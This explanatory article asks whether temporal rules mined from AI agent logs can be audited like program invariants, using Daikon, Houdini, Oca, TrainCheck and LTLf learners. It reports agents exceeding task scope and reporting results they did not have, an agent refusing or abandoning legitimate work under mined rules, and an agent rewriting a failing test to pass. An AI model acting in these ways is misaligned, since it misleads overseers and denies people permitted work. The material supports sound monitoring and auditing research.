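# Can behavioral rules mined from AI training data be audited like program invariants?

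## What would it mean to audit a rule mined from AI data?

A program invariant is a property that holds every time a running program reaches a given point. For example, a bank balance might never be negative when a withdrawal finishes. Programmers find invariants useful but rarely write them down, so researchers built tools to infer candidate invariants from a program's runs. Researchers now infer rules in a similar way from the data that shapes AI systems: recordings of experts at work, logs of AI agents using software, and people's judgments about which of two answers is better. A mined rule is one inferred from such data rather than written by hand.

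Mined rules are appealing because a short list of them is easier to read than a trained neural network. But a rule can be wrong in more than one way even when it matches all the data it was mined from.

### The terms

A trace is the recorded sequence of states or events from one run of a program or agent. For a coding agent (a language model with tools for editing files, running tests and releasing software), a trace is the log of one work session. Many such logs now exist. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyzes 143,209 of them, from 125 agent configurations. Raw logs are long and messy, so miners usually reduce each one to a string of symbols first. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) use a fixed function that turns every message in a log into one activity, such as "search" or "edit". This discards much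 of what happened, leaving between 6 and 42 distinct activities across twelve public datasets.

A demonstration is a trace that an expert produced and developers use to train or guide an AI system. The trained system's policy is the function, often a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action. "Expert" refers to a role here and doesn't guarantee quality. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, warn that flawed experts put errors into the data and that the learner may copy them.

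A likely invariant is a property that held in every observed run but may fail in others. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) give an example in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*. Their invariant detector, Daikon, reported that a stack never contains an empty (null) element, which was true only because the test program never put one there.

A specification states precisely which behaviors are allowed. Precision matters because ordinary requests are vaguer than they look. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader would return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another would remove both 2s and return 1, 3, 4. Both results follow the instruction, so a specification is needed to state which one is allowed.

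### Three sessions and three rules

Suppose a coding agent's log records five kinds of event: *edit* (the agent changes the code), *pass* and *fail* (it runs the tests, with either result), *deploy* (it releases the code to users) and *stop*. Three sessions are on record:

- (edit, pass, deploy)
- (edit, fail, edit, pass, deploy)
- (edit, pass, stop)

A miner could return any of these rules, since all three fit every session:

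- Rule A: no deploy until some test has passed.
- Rule B: after every edit, no deploy until a test passes.
- Rule C: at most one deploy per session.

Stating such rules exactly requires a logic of time. The usual choice for logs that end is LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi analyze in detail in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. A formula is true or false at a position in a trace. *Always p* is true at a position if p holds there and at every later position. *Eventually p* is true if p holds there or at some later position. *p until q* is true if q holds there or at some later position, and p holds at every position before q does. *Until* therefore requires q to hold at some point, but Rules A and B should not, because an agent that never gets a passing test and never deploys has done nothing wrong. These rules need *weak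 until*, which is true if p holds until q does or until the trace ends. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) takes *weak until* as a basic operator.

With G for always, F for eventually, X for "at the next position", W for weak until and ¬ for "not", the rules come out as:

- A: (¬deploy) W pass
- B: G(edit → ((¬deploy) W pass))
- C: G(deploy → ¬X F deploy)

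A applies once, from the start of the session, while B restarts the same check at each edit. A stricter version of B, with ordinary until, also fits the three sessions, because in all of them a passing test eventually follows every edit. A session of (edit, fail, stop), in which the agent makes an edit, fails the test and does not release, would violate the stricter version but satisfy B. Nobody could choose between the two from these logs, because they contain no such session.

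A, B and C are all safety properties. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a safety property as one that excludes some "bad thing", which happens at an identifiable point and can't be repaired afterwards. A liveness property, such as "a passing test eventually follows every edit", requires a "good thing" to happen eventually. No unfinished run can violate it, because the good thing may still happen. Ordinary "until" combines the two kinds. Alpern and Schneider had infinite runs in mind. In a log that ends, the last event settles whether the good thing happened, so De Giacomo and Vardi find the word "liveness" not quite right for finite traces. The distinction still matters in practice when rules are checked during a run. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check an agent's tool calls against temporal rules before each call executes. They can block a call that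 breaks a rule about order, but they have to leave "eventually" rules until the run is over.

Now the agent produces a fourth session, (edit, pass, edit, deploy), in which it tests one version of the code and releases another. The session satisfies A, because a test passed before the deploy, and C, because there was only one deploy, but it breaks B at the fourth event. If someone had dropped B as redundant and kept only A, their rule set would be incomplete, because it would allow behavior people meant to forbid, in this case releasing untested code.

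The session (edit, pass, deploy, edit, pass, deploy) is good work. The agent released a change, then made, tested and released another. A and B hold, but the second deploy breaks C. So C is a spurious rule, one that fits the data by accident and forbids legitimate behavior. An alarm based on C would go off at the second release in any session like this one.

B does not replace A either. A session that consists only of a single deploy breaks A but satisfies B, because B applies only after an edit. No recorded session was like this, since all of them happened to open with an edit.

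Another thousand sessions with one release each would only make C look better supported, because the logs record what agents did but don't mark what an agent must not do. Cho and colleagues cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold that, in general, no method can recover the automaton that generated a set of traces from such positive examples alone, however many there are.

Labeled failures do help, though a handful may not be enough. In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) gave their miner four runs of FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player has to reach a goal and avoid three holes. Two runs reached the goal and two ended in a hole. The miner returned two rules: the player must eventually reach the goal, and the player may never move upwards. The second rule perfectly separated the good runs from the bad ones, but it was spurious. A controller built to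 obey it went straight down and fell into a hole. After the researchers added this failure to the data, the miner returned a rule to avoid two of the holes, and the next controller fell into the third. One more failure produced the right rule. Each correction required a new failure, which is fine in a game but a poor way to learn which deploys to forbid.

### Three claims about one rule

Someone who presents a mined rule may be claiming that it fits the data, that the trained system obeys it, or that it is the rule people wanted. These claims need different evidence.

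A computer can check whether a rule fits the data by replaying a finite set of logs. A, B and C all pass this check.

A clean check of the training data can reveal little about whether the trained system obeys the rule, because the system will meet situations that the data never contained. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that systems that learn by copying are trained on the states in the demonstrations but not on the states they reach through their own errors. Such a system can therefore copy the expert's recorded actions very accurately and still fail in operation. Language models have a related problem. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), the examples used in the later stages of training demonstrate that a behavior should occur but rarely show the full boundary of when, so models pick up unintended patterns. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), checks of the training data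 by keyword and by meaning put the risk of a particular unintended behavior at 0.00%, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct showed the behavior 63.40% of the time after training on that data. The paper's own method predicted 23.20%, which was too low but still flagged the risk.

Giving a system the rules does not ensure that it behaves correctly either. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) mined 15 rules from 461 logs of coding-agent failures and gave them as instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5. They then ran 100 new tasks three times each, with a trap planted in every task. The agent did something abnormal, such as exceeding the scope of the task or reporting results it did not have, in 69.0% of runs without the rules and 26.7% of runs with them.

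An auditor cannot tell from the logs or the system whether people want the rule. Lahiri says the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Deploy rules C and A each fail one of Lahiri's two measures of quality. C is *unsound* because it rejects some valid behavior, and A is *incomplete* because it fails to reject some invalid behavior.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. An agent could obey C without exception and be worse for it. Another could break B every day although every demonstration satisfies B and everybody wants it followed. A measurement can also mix two of the claims. In 19.3% of runs with the mined rules, Dai and Wang's agent refused or abandoned legitimate work, which it never did without the rules. Some of the rules may forbid too much, or the agent may apply good rules too broadly, giving up on a whole task when it should skip one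 step. Dai and Wang lean towards the second explanation, which seems plausible because they wrote exceptions into the rules, but the overall rate does not distinguish between the two explanations, which call for quite different remedies.

### Five tests for an audit

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses "auditing" to mean a retrospective examination of an AI system's recorded behavior against a prescribed set of properties, and "monitoring" to mean the same check in real time. In that setting, the auditor is given the properties and examines the system. When a rule is mined from data, the auditor has to examine the rule too. The audit then involves five tests: whether people can read the rule, trace it to its evidence, check it against the trained system, monitor it in use, and assess what it leaves out.

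A, B and C are easy to parse, but understanding them also requires knowing how somebody or something decides that a "pass" occurred. Alamdari and colleagues call whatever makes that decision the labeling function, and their proof that a monitor's verdicts are correct assumes that it never errs. If the log records "pass" whenever the agent runs one test out of four hundred, B is a much weaker rule than it looks.

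Tracing a rule to its evidence can show how little support it has. Dai and Wang link each of their rules to the parts of the logs that support it, and the same can be done for the deploy rules. B demands more than A only when an edit comes after a passing test, and none of the three recorded sessions contains such an edit. C could fail only in a session that continues after a deploy, and no recorded session does. The data therefore provide no support for the bad rule C, or for the part of the good rule B that makes it better than A. The reason to prefer B is that people know what tests are for. The session (edit, pass, stop) adds almost no evidence, since it has no deploy that could have broken any rule. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow instructions, accounts for such cases by scoring each rule as pass, fail or not applicable. A miner that counted every "not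 applicable" as a "pass" would overstate its evidence.

To check a rule against the system, an auditor has to create situations in which the rule matters. For B, that means giving the agent tasks that require one more edit after the tests have passed, and seeing whether it runs the tests again. Such checks cover only finitely many cases, so covering every case would require a proof, if anyone can produce one for a neural network.

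Monitoring suits safety rules well. A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it unfolds, and the one for B only has to store whether the agent has edited anything since the last passing test. If it has, a deploy is a violation. A shield could use the same information to block the deploy. Alamdari and colleagues have their monitors return one of three verdicts, "violated", "satisfied" or neither yet. The third is unavoidable for a rule such as "if a valid invoice arrives, somebody must eventually pay it", because payment months later still complies. Monitoring doesn't fix a bad rule. In a team that makes several tested releases per session, a correct monitor for C would produce only false alarms.

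Assessing what a rule leaves out is probably the hardest of the five. One method Lahiri describes is to alter correct results so that they become wrong, then count how many the specification rejects. The same method works on sessions. If we delete the pass from (edit, pass, deploy), both A and B reject the result. If we instead insert an edit just before the deploy, only B rejects it. Mechanical checks like these catch things that people miss. For example, expert reviewers had rated a specification for finding the elements that two lists share as "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

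However, altering sessions only explores what the symbols can express. Dai and Wang describe an agent that is told to fix a bug without changing the tests, but rewrites the failing test instead. If it then deployed, its log would be (edit, fail, edit, pass, deploy), the same as the second session on record. A, B and C all hold, and any other rule over these five events that forbade the cheat would also forbid the honest repair. To catch the cheat, someone would have to go back and record which files each edit touched.

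## How does invariant detection find rules in program runs?

A miner can only find rules about what somebody chose to record. Daikon uses the recorded values of a program's variables, which are far tidier than an agent's log, so it is a good example of how the method works and how it can accept a false rule.

### From recorded values to candidate rules

The first step is to collect traces. A companion tool, the instrumenter, adds instructions that record the program's variables every time a method (a named block of code that other code can call) starts or finishes. The result is like a spreadsheet for each entry and exit point, with one row per call and one column per variable. Exit rows also hold the values from the start of the call, so a rule can compare values before and after. Daikon then adds columns for quantities that programmers often care about, such as the length of a list or the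 element at a given index.

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a small function that adds y to a stored number x and returns the result. In its seven example calls, x starts at 2, 13, 3, 4, 14, 5 and 6, and y is always 1.

Daikon now fills in templates. The version that Ernst and colleagues described in 2007 has 75, including "x is constant", "x is never 0", "x is at most y", "y = ax + b" and "this list is sorted". Daikon applies each template to every variable, pair or triple it fits, and checks the resulting candidates row by row. "x always starts at 2" fails on the second call, so Daikon drops it permanently. "The function returns the new x" holds for all seven calls. So does "the new x is the old x plus 1", but only because every call used the same y. A call with y = 2 would have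 refuted it.

This is a brute-force search. In a 563-line text-replacement program that Ernst and colleagues studied in 2001, the average recording point had 71 variables, 65 of which Daikon had added. Those variables form 2,485 pairs and 57,155 triples. But most candidate rules are false and fail within a few rows, so they add little to the running time.

### The chance test

Some candidate properties survive by chance, especially at points the program rarely reaches. So Daikon calculates the probability that each surviving property would appear in random data, and reports the property only if that probability is below a limit the user sets.

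Take "x is never 0". Suppose the observed values of x spread over a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, but x is never 0 itself. If all r values were equally likely, one sample would miss 0 with probability 1 − 1/r, and s independent samples would all miss it with probability

(1 − 1/r)^s

With r = 10, this is 1.08% after 43 samples and 0.97% after 44, so at a limit of 1% Daikon needs 44 samples before it reports the rule. With r = 100, it needs 459 samples.

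If a million candidate rules were pure coincidences, about 10,000 of them could pass a 1% limit. Ernst and colleagues used 1% in 2001 partly to show what spurious invariants look like, and they recommend a much smaller value for real use. They also warn that the limit is only for deciding whether a rule is worth reporting. It is not the probability that the rule is wrong.

The warning matters because the formula assumes the samples are random draws from all the values x could take. If the person who wrote the tests never thought of a case where x is 0, that assumption is false. With a thousand samples, the formula still gives 0.9^1000, which is below 10^−45, so the false rule that x is never 0 looks almost certain. More samples from the same tests make it look even more certain.

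In one of the 2001 experiments, the researchers took a textbook program that sums the N elements of an array and ran it on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements each. Daikon recovered the textbook's specification and a crucial condition the textbook had left out, that N must equal the array's length. It also reported that N is always between 7 and 13. When the researchers ran the program on another 100 arrays with the same average length but much more varied lengths and values, the rules specific to the first set disappeared.

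Repeated values can also make a rule pass the test without enough evidence. In the first experiment, Daikon reported an upper limit on the array's elements at the top of the program's loop but not at the program's entry, even though the arrays were identical at both points. The loop ran several times per array, and Daikon counted each pass as new evidence. Ernst and colleagues later changed Daikon to count a value only once until the program sets the variable again. A miner of agent logs would presumably need a similar correction if many sessions were nearly identical.

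### What Daikon reports about a stack

The list of surviving invariants is still too long to read, so Daikon prunes it. If an index is at most the array's length minus 1, Daikon doesn't need to add that it is less than the length. In 2007, Ernst and colleagues reported that removing such redundancies cut the number of invariants to check by 99%. Daikon can also skip comparisons between unrelated quantities. For example, a temperature may always be smaller than the number of seconds since 1970, but that comparison isn't useful. According to Daikon's current manual, users should run a Java program twice, first to work out which variables are comparable and then to record their values.

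The standard example of the output is StackAr, a Java class that stores a stack in an array of fixed size. A variable, topOfStack, holds the position of the top element, or −1 if the stack is empty. Daikon's report includes these rules:

- topOfStack is at least −1 and at most the array's length minus 1.
- Every array slot above topOfStack is null.
- Nobody creates a stack with a negative capacity.
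- Every element in the stack is non-null.

The bounds on topOfStack describe how the class really works. The rule about empty slots reflects good practice, since the code clears a slot after removing its element. The capacity rule is a real requirement, because the class would fail with a negative capacity. Only the rule about non-null elements happens to hold because of the tests that were run.

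All four rules look alike in the output, so someone has to read the code or try pushing a null to find the one that holds only in the tests. Ernst and colleagues still consider that rule useful because it points to a gap in the tests. That's fair when a programmer reads it and can quickly write the missing test. The rule would be less useful in a monitor, which would raise a false alarm at the first legitimate null.

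A rule can also be informative because it is weaker than expected. Two programmers adding a feature to the text-replacement program believed that one index was always smaller than another, but Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal. They looked up the calls in which the two were equal and found that the program sometimes wrote past the end of a 100-element array. Apparently nobody had noticed the bug, although the program came with 5,542 test cases.

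### Checking candidates against the code

Tests can refute a rule, but they can't show that it holds on runs nobody has made. A static checker sometimes can, because it analyzes the program's text without running it. ESC/Java, a static checker that uses an automatic theorem prover, has since confirmed many of Daikon's rules. It checks one method at a time and relies on annotations, which are rules written into the code, for information about the other methods. Programmers were reluctant to write these annotations, so Flanagan and Leino built a tool that generates candidate annotations, described in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (2000).

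Houdini starts with far more guesses than it will keep, such as that every object reference is non-null. It also compares each whole-number variable in a class with others, and with constants such as −1, 0 and 1, using all six comparison operators. It inserts all the guesses into the program and runs the checker ESC/Java, which warns about each guess it cannot confirm. Houdini deletes those guesses and runs the checker again, because ESC/Java may have relied on a deleted guess to confirm another. It repeats this until a round deletes nothing. The remaining guesses are the unique largest set that the checker accepts together. Contradictory guesses such as "f < 0" and "f ≥ 0" cause no problem, because the code that first sets f has to break at least one of them.

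On a 36,000-line program, Houdini made 25,703 guesses and 31% survived. This overstates how much it learned, since many of the survivors hold in every Java program (an array's length is always at least −1, for example). Others survive because nothing tests them. For each method, Houdini guesses the precondition "false", which no call can satisfy, so the guess survives only if ESC/Java finds no call to the method. 17% of these guesses survived. Every other guess about what callers pass to those methods also survived, because ESC/Java found no call that could contradict it.

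Houdini throws away true rules that ESC/Java fails to confirm, whereas Daikon keeps false rules that the tests fail to refute. Houdini also never guesses a rule containing "or", which Flanagan and Leino name as a cause of false alarms. Its guarantee has gaps as well, because ESC/Java misses some errors by design and Houdini has to make assumptions about unchecked outside libraries. The 36,000-line program produced 774 warnings with favorable assumptions, such as that library methods never return null, and 2,037 with cautious ones. The favorable assumptions save a lot of work but can hide real faults.

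The run on that program was also slow, taking 62 hours. To reduce the time, the researchers built a prototype that first runs the program to refute some of the guesses, much as Daikon does, so that ESC/Java has fewer to check.

Even a rule that a checker has proved describes only what the code does, which may not be what anyone intended. Flanagan and Leino give the example of a method that returns the first character of a text and crashes if it receives null. The programmer intends callers never to pass null, and Houdini guesses that rule. But if ESC/Java finds one call that might pass null, Houdini deletes the intended rule, even if that call is a bug. Flanagan and Leino were surprised to find that the most important part of Houdini's display was the list of deleted guesses and the reasons for deleting them.

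### Letting a language model propose the rules

Daikon and Houdini can only find rules that fit their patterns. Spring, a widely used Java framework, has a method that converts a collection into a requested type. If the collection is already of a suitable type, the method returns it unchanged. Daikon can't express this rule, because checking whether the type is suitable requires calling one of Spring's own methods. It reported only that the method doesn't change one internal object.

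Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, replace the templates with a language model. Their tool, Oca, found the Spring rule. For each method entry and exit, Oca gives the model the method's code and an outline of the surrounding class, including its documentation, and asks for up to five candidate rules. It discards any that do not compile, inserts the rest into the program as checks, and runs the project's existing tests. It drops a candidate as soon as the check is false or crashes. Oca reports the candidates that ran at least once and never failed.

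Oca does not test whether a rule held by chance, so a candidate can survive on one successful check. It relies instead on the model to propose a few sensible rules. The researchers chose the prompt by counting how many candidates survived. That count indicates little about quality, which they measured separately, because it rewards trivially true rules as much as interesting ones.

If a model can write arbitrary checks, it may write one that calls the program's own code, which can change the program's state or never finish. When a test that used to pass starts failing, Oca searches for the candidates responsible and disables them. When a run hangs, Oca kills it and disables the candidate being checked at the time. It still misses side effects that the tests don't detect.

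To find out how many of the reported rules were true, the researchers took 50 from each tool, across six large open-source projects. One researcher rewrote Daikon's rules as Java expressions so that the other two could not tell which tool had produced each rule. These two judged whether each rule followed from the program and its programmers' expressed intent. They agreed on 89 of the 100 rules, and a third author settled the rest. In the final count, 9 of Oca's 50 rules (18%) and 38 of Daikon's 50 (76%) were false.

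Luck in the sampling can't explain a gap that large, but the exact figures deserve caution. The 100 rules came from only 19 methods. On three of the six projects, Daikon could not process a complete trace and used a sample of the calls, so some false rules may have survived because the sample lacked the call that would have refuted them. Oca's model was also given the documentation, which is some of the best evidence of what programmers intend, whereas a trained neural network has no comments explaining what each part is for.

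Arvan and colleagues also tested whether the rules could expose real bugs. They inferred rules from 25 buggy programs, leaving out the tests that reveal the bug. A rule exposed the bug if it failed when they ran those tests but held throughout the tests of the repaired program. In one case, both tools inferred that a sum of squared errors is never negative, but a rounding error in the bug-revealing test produced a value of about −7 × 10^−15. Oca exposed nine bugs and Daikon four. Five of Oca's nine came from one project, Collections, where Daikon exposed one. In the other four projects combined, Oca exposed four and Daikon three, so Oca's advantage here is much less secure than in the review.

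The evidence that Oca can express more kinds of rules than Daikon is stronger. On average across eleven projects, 28% of Oca's rules call a project-specific method and 5% relate more than three variables, neither of which Daikon's rules can do. Oca also took less time and disk space overall, at 566 minutes and 27 GB against Daikon's 2,817 minutes and 827 GB, although Daikon was faster on four of the projects. Oca's use of a language model cost about $55. These results cover only Java programs and one fairly small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so a stronger model might do better.

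A better proposer doesn't make up for a narrow set of tests, though. Oca's nine false rules and Daikon's 38 all survived because no test refuted them. One partial remedy is to generate more tests. Arvan and colleagues cite work by Balestra and colleagues, who had a language model write tests specifically to refute inferred rules. The new tests eliminated up to 12% of the invalid rules.

### Invariants of a training run

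Invariant detection also applies to the software that trains neural networks, which can go wrong without crashing. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls these faults silent errors and introduces TrainCheck, an invariant detector built to catch them.

The main example is BLOOM-176B, a large language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs (the processors used for AI training) over three and a half months. The engineers split most of the model's layers across GPUs but kept full copies of some small layers on several of them. Those copies should always be identical. But a bug in gradient clipping, a step that limits the size of each update, applied the limit to these layers only on the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. Training continued, the usual measures of progress looked normal, and nobody noticed for ten days.

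Most layers are split across GPUs, so the candidate rule that weights match across GPUs is false for most weights. In the traces that TrainCheck analyzed, the rule held in one case for every 38 in which it failed. A detector that drops candidates at the first counterexample would discard this rule, and so would one that keeps only the rules that usually hold. TrainCheck keeps the failures and looks for a precondition, which is a condition that is true whenever the rule holds and false whenever it fails. Here the precondition is that the weights are on different GPUs and the software has marked them as not split. If TrainCheck can't find a precondition, it discards the rule as superficial.

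TrainCheck inferred this rule from a run on just two GPUs. When the researchers reproduced the bug, the faulty clipping began in the second training step and TrainCheck reported it in the third. They reproduced 20 silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitor overall signals such as loss (the model's error on its training task) together caught 2. The researchers designed TrainCheck's templates after studying past errors, which could have inflated the result, but 14 of the 20 errors were not in that study. TrainCheck also helped find six previously undiagnosed bugs.

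On training programs with no known bugs, TrainCheck's false positive rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six example programs, and below 5% with two or three. A single report can still contain many false alarms. For one of the six new bugs, the researchers used rules learned from an example that trained a quite different kind of model. TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. The 48 false alarms included 26 about a function the program never called because its model didn't need it, and 7 about constants from the original example, such as a setting that had always been 0.5. These are the same kind of mistake as StackAr's non-null elements. Jiang and colleagues say the false alarms were easy to dismiss, which is plausible for someone who knows both models.

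TrainCheck's rules cover the training process, not the trained model's behavior. For example, they require that copied weights stay equal, that the update step changes the model, and that certain functions run in the right order. Jiang and colleagues treat testing trained models as a separate problem. If a coding agent is trained on sessions full of untested releases, the training run can satisfy all of these invariants while the agent learns to release untested code.

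## How are rules about order and timing learned from demonstrations?

Daikon's rules describe one moment in a run or compare the start and end of one call. The deploy rules concern order, since they require a passing test between an edit and a release. To mine rules like these, researchers usually start with whole traces, each labeled good or bad, and look for a small temporal formula that is true of every good trace and false of every bad one. The formula should be small so that people can read it.

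The task would be trivial if the formula didn't have to be small. Neider and Gavran (2018) point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* that a program could record where each good trace first differs from each bad trace, then join these differences with "and" and "or". The resulting formula always separates the two groups, but it only restates the data.

### Searching for a small formula

The simplest method is to fill in a template, as Daikon does. Texada, a tool from 2015, takes a temporal formula with blanks and tries different events in them. Rule B, for example, has the form "after every x, no y until z". With five kinds of event, there are 60 ways to fill the three blanks without repeating an event. On the three recorded sessions, (edit, pass, deploy), (edit, fail, edit, pass, deploy) and (edit, pass, stop), 38 of the 60 resulting rules hold. Of these, 24 describe what happens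 after a deploy or a stop, and they hold only because no session continues past either.

Now suppose someone adds the session (edit, pass, edit, deploy), which breaks B but not A or C, and labels it bad. That rules out A and C and leaves B. Of the other 37 surviving rules, the session breaks only three, all of which restrict editing after a passing test. This one bad session separates A from B, which no number of good sessions like the first three could have done.

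Neider and Gavran use a solver to find the shape of the formula, so they don't need templates. They treat a formula as a tree with an operator or an event at each node, and use yes/no variables to describe an unknown tree of n nodes. Some variables record which symbol is at each node and which nodes are its children. Others record whether the part of the formula starting at each node is true at each position of each trace. Constraints make these values follow the meaning of the operators, and require the whole formula to be true at the start of every good trace and false at the start of every bad one. A SAT solver, a program that looks for yes/no values that satisfy a set of constraints, either finds a formula of size n or proves that none exists. The search starts at n = 1 and goes up, so the first formula it finds is as small as possible.

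Neider and Gavran tested this on 192 samples, each with 50 to 5,000 positions split into traces of ten. On samples with more than about 2,000 positions, the solver often ran out of time. A faster version solves small subsets of the traces and joins the resulting formulas with a decision tree. With the best settings, it finished all 192 samples, taking 21 seconds on average, and its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as those from the slower version.

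The researchers also tried the solver on a real protocol for three servers to elect a leader. They gave it 20 message orderings in which the servers ended up with different leaders and 20 in which they agreed. The solver correctly identified the difference, returning a formula that meant server 1 committed to a leader before it received a message from server 2. This took a lot of manual work. For example, the researchers had to hide which leader each server chose, because otherwise the solver could have returned the obvious fact that the servers chose different ones.

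The main alternative to a solver is to enumerate formulas from the smallest up. An enumerator stores each formula as one bit string per trace, with one bit per position, so "next" just shifts the string. Two formulas with identical bits are indistinguishable on the data, so the enumerator keeps only one. Even so, the search soon becomes too large. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the number of candidates, which grows roughly sevenfold with each added symbol.

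Their tool, Scarlet, therefore enumerates only "directed" formulas, which fix the order in which events occur, such as "visit the office and later the trash container". It then joins them with "and" and "or". Scarlet reports a formula as soon as it finds one and keeps looking for smaller ones. It leaves out the until operators, so it could not return A or B as written, since both use weak until. Of the three deploy rules, only C, the spurious one, does not use weak until.

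*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents Bolt, which enumerates all formulas up to size 8, including those with "until". If none of them separates the traces, Bolt stops adding temporal operators and only combines the formulas it has with "and" and "or". It then needs only one bit per trace for each formula, so it can build much larger formulas. It keeps the 100 most accurate combinations of each size. If it still can't separate the traces, it splits them into smaller groups and solves those separately.

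Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt and Scarlet on 15,595 tasks, most with between 5 and 100 traces of each label. Each trace had 16 to 64 positions. With a limit of 60 seconds per task, Bolt solved 92% and Scarlet 74%. The gap was widest on 500 tasks that each had one good trace and many bad ones that differed from it in only a few places. Bolt solved 304 of these and Scarlet 3. This is encouraging for auditing, where a bad session may be a good one with an extra edit. But a task counts as solved if the tool returns any formula that separates the good traces from the bad, even if a different formula generated them. The benchmark therefore measures how well the tools fit data, and gives little evidence of how often they find the intended rule.

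No method is likely to be fast in every case. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) prove that, for formulas without "until" or negation, finding the smallest one that fits the examples is NP-complete for most sets of operators, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the data. The problem is hard even when the only operators are "eventually" and "and" and there are only three kinds of event.

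One of their proofs shows the source of the difficulty. Suppose each good trace contains some events from a long list and the bad trace contains none of them. Finding the shortest rule of the form "eventually a or b or c" that separates the good traces from the bad one means choosing the smallest set of events that includes at least one from every good trace, which is a classic hard problem.

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, extend the result to "until", for infinite traces. They find that the problem is hard when a formula may contain any number of operators that join two parts, such as "and" or "until", but easy in theory when that number has a limit fixed in advance. B has only two such operators, so hardness is mostly a problem for rules much longer than the deploy rules.

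### When the smallest formula is the wrong one

The labeled bad session ruled out A and C, but that does not mean a search for the smallest formula would return B. Counting each operator and event as one symbol, B has seven. The rule "a passing test eventually follows every edit" has five:

G(edit → F pass)

It is true of all three good sessions and false of the bad one, so a smallest-formula miner would return it instead of B. But it wrongly forbids (edit, fail, stop), where the agent gives up without releasing anything, and wrongly allows (edit, deploy, pass), where the agent releases before testing. Another five-symbol formula, the absurd "the fourth event is not a deploy", also fits the sessions.

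Labeling two more sequences, (edit, deploy, pass) as bad and (edit, edit, pass, deploy) as good, would rule out both of these formulas. But the six-symbol formula for "never deploy immediately after an edit" would still fit, and it would allow an agent to release code that had just failed its test.

In FrozenLake, a game about reaching a goal without falling into a hole, Kouteili and colleagues found that the smallest formula separating wins from losses was often just "eventually reach the goal". That formula doesn't help a player avoid holes, so they changed Bolt to require two formulas, one about what must eventually happen and one about what must always hold. This works because they knew that the game had both kinds of rule.

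### Good traces alone

Many datasets contain no labeled failures. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) note that collecting failures in medicine or driving could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. Demonstrations are also, by definition, meant to show good behavior.

When only good traces are available, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which allows every trace. A formula that lists the observed traces and forbids all others also fits. To avoid both extremes, Roy and colleagues set a maximum formula size. Among the formulas within that size that fit, they choose one whose set of allowed traces does not strictly contain that of any other.

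The result then depends heavily on the size limit. "A and B" has 12 symbols, and "A and B and C" has 20. With a limit of 20 or more, the method can never return "A and B", because adding C still fits the data and allows fewer behaviors. A lower limit may exclude C, but it may also exclude some good rule. The method gives a tight description of what the agent did, which is useful, but it also favors adding C because that makes the description tighter.

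Gold's 1967 theorem shows that a cleverer method would not remove the problem. Gold considered a learner that receives an endless sequence of good examples and revises its guess after each one. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the right rule. According to Roy and colleagues, Gold's impossibility result covers LTLf formulas.

Versions of rule C show why. Take the rules "at most one deploy", "at most two deploys" and so on, together with "any number of deploys". Suppose a learner can identify every rule that has a limit. We show it sessions with at most one deploy until it guesses "at most one", then add sessions with two until it guesses "at most two", and continue with higher limits forever, making sure that every possible session eventually appears. The whole sequence is a valid sample of "any number", but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that settled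 on "any number" early would avoid this, but it would be wrong whenever there was a limit.

The theorem rules out a method that is guaranteed to work for every rule in such a family. A miner can still be right about a particular rule if there is a reason to prefer that rule beyond its fit to the demonstrations.

### Reasons to prefer one fitting rule

One possible reason to favor one rule over another is a prior, a judgment made before seeing the data about which rules are plausible. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, consider only formulas made of three kinds of condition: things that must always hold, subtasks that someone must complete, and orderings between subtasks. Their prior includes each candidate condition of the first two kinds with a probability of 0.8. In their preferred version, a demonstration that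 satisfies a formula with n conditions then multiplies that formula's weight by 2ⁿ, because a demonstration is less likely to meet many conditions by chance than few.

An extra condition that all k demonstrations satisfy therefore gains a factor of 2ᵏ. If "at most one deploy" were listed among the conditions that must always hold, the prior would favor including it by 4 to 1 and the three sessions would favor it by another 8 to 1, for combined odds of 32 to 1. Each further session with a single deploy would double those odds. The prior protects against C only if its designer already doubts C.

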